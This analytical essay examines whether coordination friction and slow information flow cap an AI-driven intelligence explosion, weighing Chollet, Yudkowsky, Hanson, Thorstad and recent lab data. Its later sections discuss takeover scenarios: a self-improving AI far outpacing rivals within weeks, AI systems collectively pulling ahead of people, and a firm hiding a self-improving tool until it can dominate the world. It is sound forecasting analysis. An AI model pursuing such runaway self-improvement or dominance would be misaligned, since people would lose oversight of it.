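Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration in the company's progress, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that could be due to chance. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human corrections. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November, however, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was driving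 the recent leap in the models' abilities. Both accounts may be right if the help is real but still too small to stand out in six months of test scores. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares measured rates.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Their success rate varied from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. Uneven ability like this can end a burst of progress early. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, two necessary processes each use half the computing power. If AI cuts one process's use to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other.

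OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. Taken literally, a team with 60 per cent of its staff and the agents is as good as a full team without them, so the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. This would make progress 67 per cent faster if λ is 1, but only 29 per cent faster if λ is 0.5. These answers are opinions, but they show how much smaller the agents' benefit could be for the whole company than for an individual researcher.

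Benchmark results have grown faster than any of these company figures. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Early in 2026, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

These benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and progress may be slower where answers are harder to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Ord adds that time horizons are a poor test for an explosion, because a system that never made a mistake on a narrow set of tasks would have an infinite time horizon without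 being infinitely intelligent.

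## The argument that these limits bound an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

AI has begun to speed up AI research, and nobody knows where the speed-up will end. Some people argue that friction and poor information will end it early. Their argument has four premises:

1. A network of people, models and tools improves AI. No single mind does it alone.
2. A network improves no faster than good information moves through it and its members absorb it.
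3. AI cannot quickly remove the limits on that movement.
4. The limits that remain bind early enough to matter.

If all four premises hold, an intelligence explosion has a modest top speed. The argument depends heavily on how low that speed is. If friction capped progress at 100 times its present pace, the first three premises could all be true, but AI would still make a century's progress in a year.

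### Chollet's model of science

The AI researcher François Chollet comes closest to holding the whole argument. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" is quoted at length in Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people. He thinks civilisation as a whole has long been improving its own ability to solve problems, so the loop that Good predicted is already running. On his account, better brains would not speed up the loop, because each improved part leaves some other part as the bottleneck.

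Chollet connected this to friction in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*). He imagined a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. Air resistance still holds it to a top speed, and without air, another limit would take over. He thinks science works the same way. More researchers spend more time keeping up with each other, newcomers have more to learn, and the cheap experiments are already done. As evidence, he cited work in which Michael Nielsen had experts rate the importance of past discoveries. The ratings stayed roughly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine, while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Chollet said he was offering an argument, not a proof.

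Even if Chollet is right that science progresses linearly, that progress can be fast. Suppose each doubling of research effort adds one unit of progress. If universities have to train the researchers, effort might double every 20 years, adding one unit each time. If AI agents do the research and their number doubles every six months, progress is still linear but 40 times as fast. Chollet also suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress steady, because easy discoveries accumulate when investment falls and someone then makes them. If so, the steady pace of past progress partly reflects how much people chose to spend, and it doesn't show how fast science could go.

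The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have been so influential. He disagreed about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because it uses its own results. Quantum physics helped people build computers, for example, and computer simulations now help physicists. Barak and Chollet describe the same loop but disagree about how much progress it produces, which depends on how one measures progress.

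In 2017, Chollet wrote that civilisation would develop superhuman AI over centuries. He now thinks artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that learns new tasks as efficiently as people do, could arrive by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a March 2026 interview. His new laboratory is looking for systems that can keep improving without people in the loop. His newer view is compatible with the 2017 essay, since a machine could match people and still run into bottlenecks. But he attributed much of the friction in science to slow human learning and communication, which he is now working to remove.

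### Is a network different from a single mind?

Yudkowsky responds to the first premise that it matters little whether a computing system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it pursues its goals coherently when seen from outside. The consequences for an observer would be the same.

However, a group must use some of its resources to stay coherent. Teams of AI agents often spend much of their budget on messages, and some do worse than one agent. As an example of how badly people can combine their intelligence, Yudkowsky himself cites a chess game that world champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech for the crowd's failure to make better use of thousands of brains.

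This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a single well-connected mind can beat a badly connected network. It is weaker evidence that a mind can do without a network, because Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players. The group also had to agree on each move, whereas scientists can work on many questions at once.

Evans and colleagues go further than Chollet by arguing that even one AI model contains a kind of society. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce debates between different points of view as they work through a problem, although nobody trained them to. Strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate on hard problems. However, all the voices in such a debate come from the same weights and can immediately read everything the others write. The debate therefore has little of the friction found between people, but the voices probably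 share the same blind spots.

Evans and colleagues accept the first premise without drawing Chollet's conclusion. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and later trillions. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They compare this kind of growth to a city's. They do not doubt that intelligence will become radically more powerful, but they worry about whether people will build the institutions to manage it. So accepting that an intelligence explosion will be social does not commit one to thinking it must be slow.

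At present, the network premise is clearly true of AI research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but the system that improves itself is still the company as a whole. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists other people involved, including those who turn small trial models into large ones, find new data and check that the result is safe. AI may take a long time to learn to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

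This network is changing, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code until 2025, then agents that could write and edit whole files. If agents take over the remaining jobs, the network will consist mostly of copies of a few models with fast connections between them. It would still be a network, but that doesn't establish how much friction it would have.

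### Learning without a teacher

AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind announced in 2017, seems to refute the premise that progress depends on information moving between minds. People had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many centuries. The program started with only the rules, played against itself, and after three days was far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person, working out the game alone, could beat the lowest-ranked professional. If a program can surpass human knowledge of Go without human help, he sees no strong reason why another could not do the same for reasoning or scientific research.

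AlphaGo Zero learned without teachers, but it still needed information. DeepMind reports that it played 4.9 million games in those three days, or about 19 a second. A professional playing 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many. The rules also decided each result with certainty, so the program never learned from a wrong score. The premise holds if it covers information that a system produces for itself, but then it means little more than that learning requires evidence. How quickly a system can get reliable answers limits how quickly it can learn.

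Several recent AI successes are in fields where results can be checked quickly. According to Summify's summary, Chollet attributes the success of AI coding agents to tests that show whether a program works. A proof checker does the same for mathematics. According to Hindustan Times, designing algorithms seemed to be one of the safer jobs in AI research until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. New algorithms can also be checked quickly, because a computer can run them and measure how well they perform.

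AI research as a whole only partly fits this pattern, as Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, explains in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. An agent can work alone on lowering a model's test loss, its error on text it did not see in training, because every trial produces a score. But people don't necessarily find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers have to balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the last stage of training lies in the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

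Yudkowsky points out that human civilisation also taught itself science. That took thousands of years, partly because people had to wait for crops to grow and patients to recover. Self-play is therefore a good reply only for the parts of AI research that a computer can score without testing in the real world. Nobody has measured how much of AI research that is.

### Copying, merging and collective superintelligence

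Chollet argues that progress slows as scientists spend longer in training. Yudkowsky replies that this is a problem for human brains, because every newborn has to start from nothing. Developers can copy a trained AI system as quickly as a file. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

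In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many fields. He distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and quality superintelligence, which thinks better than people at any speed. A collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately. Bostrom adds that if the members became integrated closely enough, they might turn into a single mind. If so, friction between the members is what keeps them separate, and removing it would raise the quality of their thinking as well as their number.

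Copying alone doesn't achieve that, because copies tend to make the same mistakes and each can read only so much. Lambert expects extra agents to add less and less for this reason. He says a researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, some people can use 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Those figures reflect the limits of human managers, which would no longer matter if agents managed one another. Lambert predicts that AI managers will soon meet the same problem, but he gives no evidence for it. His stronger argument is that similar models draw on the same range of ideas, so more of them produce more repetition.

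Besides copying a model, developers can merge the copies by averaging the changes in their weights. If 1,000 copies each spend a day on a different task, the merged model may learn something from all 1,000 days. Training already works much like this, with many chips processing different examples and the system averaging the resulting adjustments. But averaging helps by reducing the random error in each adjustment, and once that error is small, more copies add little because each adjustment has to wait for the one before it. Merging is therefore a good reply to the claim that AI must pass on knowledge as slowly as people do, though it doesn't make learning instant.

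The faster a mind thinks, the longer every outside delay seems to it. The table shows how long three delays would seem to minds of different speeds.

| Speed of thought | A message to the far side of the Earth, at the speed of light | A one-hour test | A 30-day experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.07 seconds | 1 hour | 30 days |
| 100 times human | 7 seconds | 4 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 times human | 11 minutes | 14 months | 820 years |
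| 1 million times human | 19 hours | 114 years | 82,000 years |

Rather than sit idle for 82,000 years, a very fast mind could plan the experiment more carefully, run a smaller one or work out part of the answer from existing data. Yudkowsky expects faster researchers to choose experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. Those choices make the waits fewer and shorter, but the outside world still determines how long the remaining ones last.

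The Technologik blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that more barriers would survive better AI than people assume. A reader objects in the comments that the research groups Forethought and the AI Futures Project have written whole reports on how strong diminishing returns and shortages of computing power are. Both have a point. AI can remove much of the friction caused by human lifespans and the speed of speech and reading, perhaps quickly, but faster thinking does not shorten a physical test. The third premise holds for some limits and fails for others, so the argument depends on how much the remaining ones slow progress.

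### How high is the limit?

Yudkowsky says it is a common mistake to reason that something is "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast and who have computers but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would have to wait for their computers. By contrast, he thinks that giving today's researchers computers that are 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

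If thinking 1,000 times as fast makes progress only 50 times as fast, as this guess assumes, then by Amdahl's law researchers must currently spend about 1.9 per cent of their time on work that cannot be sped up.

| Share of the work that faster thinking cannot speed up | Speed-up with thinking 1,000 times as fast | Time for ten years' progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 2.5 months |
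| 10% | 9.9 | 1 year |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5 years |

Yudkowsky and Chollet therefore disagree about a measurable quantity. If 2 per cent of AI research consists of waiting for something other than thought, the maximum speed is far above human speed and the fourth premise fails. If the share is 50 per cent, the maximum speed is modest.

The data so far leave nearly all of this range open. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, which gives a speed-up of about 1.8 from AI alone. Under Amdahl's law, the fixed share then cannot be more than 1/1.8, or about 55 per cent, and every row of the table meets that condition. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company's stock went on sale. The fixed share could also change, because researchers who think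 faster may find ways to avoid waiting, and models may become so complicated that testing them takes longer.

The strength of the feedback loop also affects the top speed. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues gave a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold, so by their measure it would have to be only 1.7 times as strong. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 times the original. Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, for a total of only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original. Assuming that both estimates measure the same loop, they disagree about whether the boost is substantial or small. Neither describes a runaway process at present, and Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly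 underestimated AI.

Expert opinion gives more support to the possibility of an intelligence explosion than to any particular speed. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion. According to the Hindustan Times, a self-improving AI is likely to face speed limits "at least at first", which leaves open how long they would last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to create its successor without human help by the end of 2028.

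The four-premise argument rules out infinite growth, but Ord's theorem already does so for any loop with a minimum trip time. Showing that the top speed is modest would require evidence about how long the unavoidable steps take and how much AI improves on each trip. Chollet's comparison with science doesn't provide that evidence, because people did the thinking in science.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

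The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis without relying on any premise about networks. If he is right, growth may slow even if AI systems share everything they know. The Global Priorities Institute explains his point that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes substantial when self-improvement has to continue for many cycles. For example, if productivity falls by 5 per cent a cycle, only about 8 per cent of it remains after 50 cycles.

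Thorstad also questions whether better hardware makes AI proportionately more intelligent. In the Global Priorities Institute summary, he cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. Whether gains count as linear or exponential, however, depends partly on the unit chosen. In chess, one of the study's cases, players are rated on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, the rating rises by equal steps, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple at each step.

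The choice of unit does not answer Thorstad's objection, however. An explosion depends on whether a better system builds its successor proportionately faster, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Neither a chess rating nor the odds can settle that. Thorstad argues that people who predict an explosion need evidence for the thesis, and that the record of hardware and research gives them little.

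His bottleneck argument is harder to accept in its strongest form. The summaries compare AI to a bottle whose narrow neck limits the flow, and conclude that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion. A step that never gets faster would hold progress to a finite speed, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an explosion in the ordinary sense. If that step takes up 2 per cent of the time, speeding up the rest could still make progress almost 50 times as fast.

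Yudkowsky adds that people find ways round bottlenecks, since the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. That is a fair reply to the idea that a bottleneck stops growth, but the same economy has grown by only about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, so the example is also consistent with bottlenecks limiting growth to a modest rate.

### Who pulls ahead

Friction between AI projects raises the separate question of whether one of them could leave the others far behind. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself until it far surpassed everything else within weeks, or even hours. Hanson expected many projects to advance together because they would learn from one another.

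Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate the world. The closest real case he knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually supplies them.

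Hanson listed information leaks among the things that would keep rivals close together, along with shared standards, which make leaked information easier to understand and use. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs represent what they know in different ways, so each project would find it easier to relearn something from examples than to import it from a rival. The two eventually agreed that much depends on what makes an AI system better. If progress comes mainly from accumulated content, projects can share it and advance together, but if it comes from a few deep insights about design, the project that finds them may pull ahead. Hanson calculated that 20 insights that each doubled a system's ability would make it about a million times as effective, but he saw no sign of such a series.

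Later developments favour Hanson on some of these points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, argues that sharing knowledge between neural networks proved easier than Yudkowsky had expected. Developers reuse parts of one model in another and can sometimes average two models' weights. Commenters object that averaging requires models with the same starting point and early training, so it would not work between most large language models, and that developers usually train new models from scratch. But a company can train its model on a rival's answers even if the two models have different designs. Knowledge therefore passes more easily between copies of a model than between companies.

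Faster growth makes any remaining delay between companies more important. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at any moment.

| Growth in a year | Follower one month behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.8 | 32 |

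A six-month lead that hardly matters today could be decisive if growth accelerated. As the leader improved faster, rivals would have to copy faster to keep the same ratio between their capabilities and the leader's. Companies have reasons to prevent copying. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Friction between companies can therefore concentrate growth even while friction inside each company falls.

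The form of the knowledge also affects how long a lead lasts. In Summify's summary, Chollet suggests that a true general intelligence might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. Discovering such a program could give one project a sudden lead, as Yudkowsky feared. But the program would be no longer than an ordinary novel, so a single leak could end the lead if others had a good enough store of knowledge to use it.

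Hanson's conclusion is about how evenly growth is spread, and he did not think shared growth would be slow. He thought the historical record gave reason to watch for a jump, sometime in the next century, to a world growth rate 100 to 1,000 times as high. At 3 per cent a year the economy doubles in about 23 years. At 100 times that rate it would double in 12 weeks, and at 1,000 times in just over a week.

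Yudkowsky replied that even if no AI pulls ahead of the others, they may all pull ahead of people. AI systems can pass knowledge to each other in seconds, but people can take it in only as fast as they can understand it, as the mathematicians now working through OpenAI's proofs are finding.
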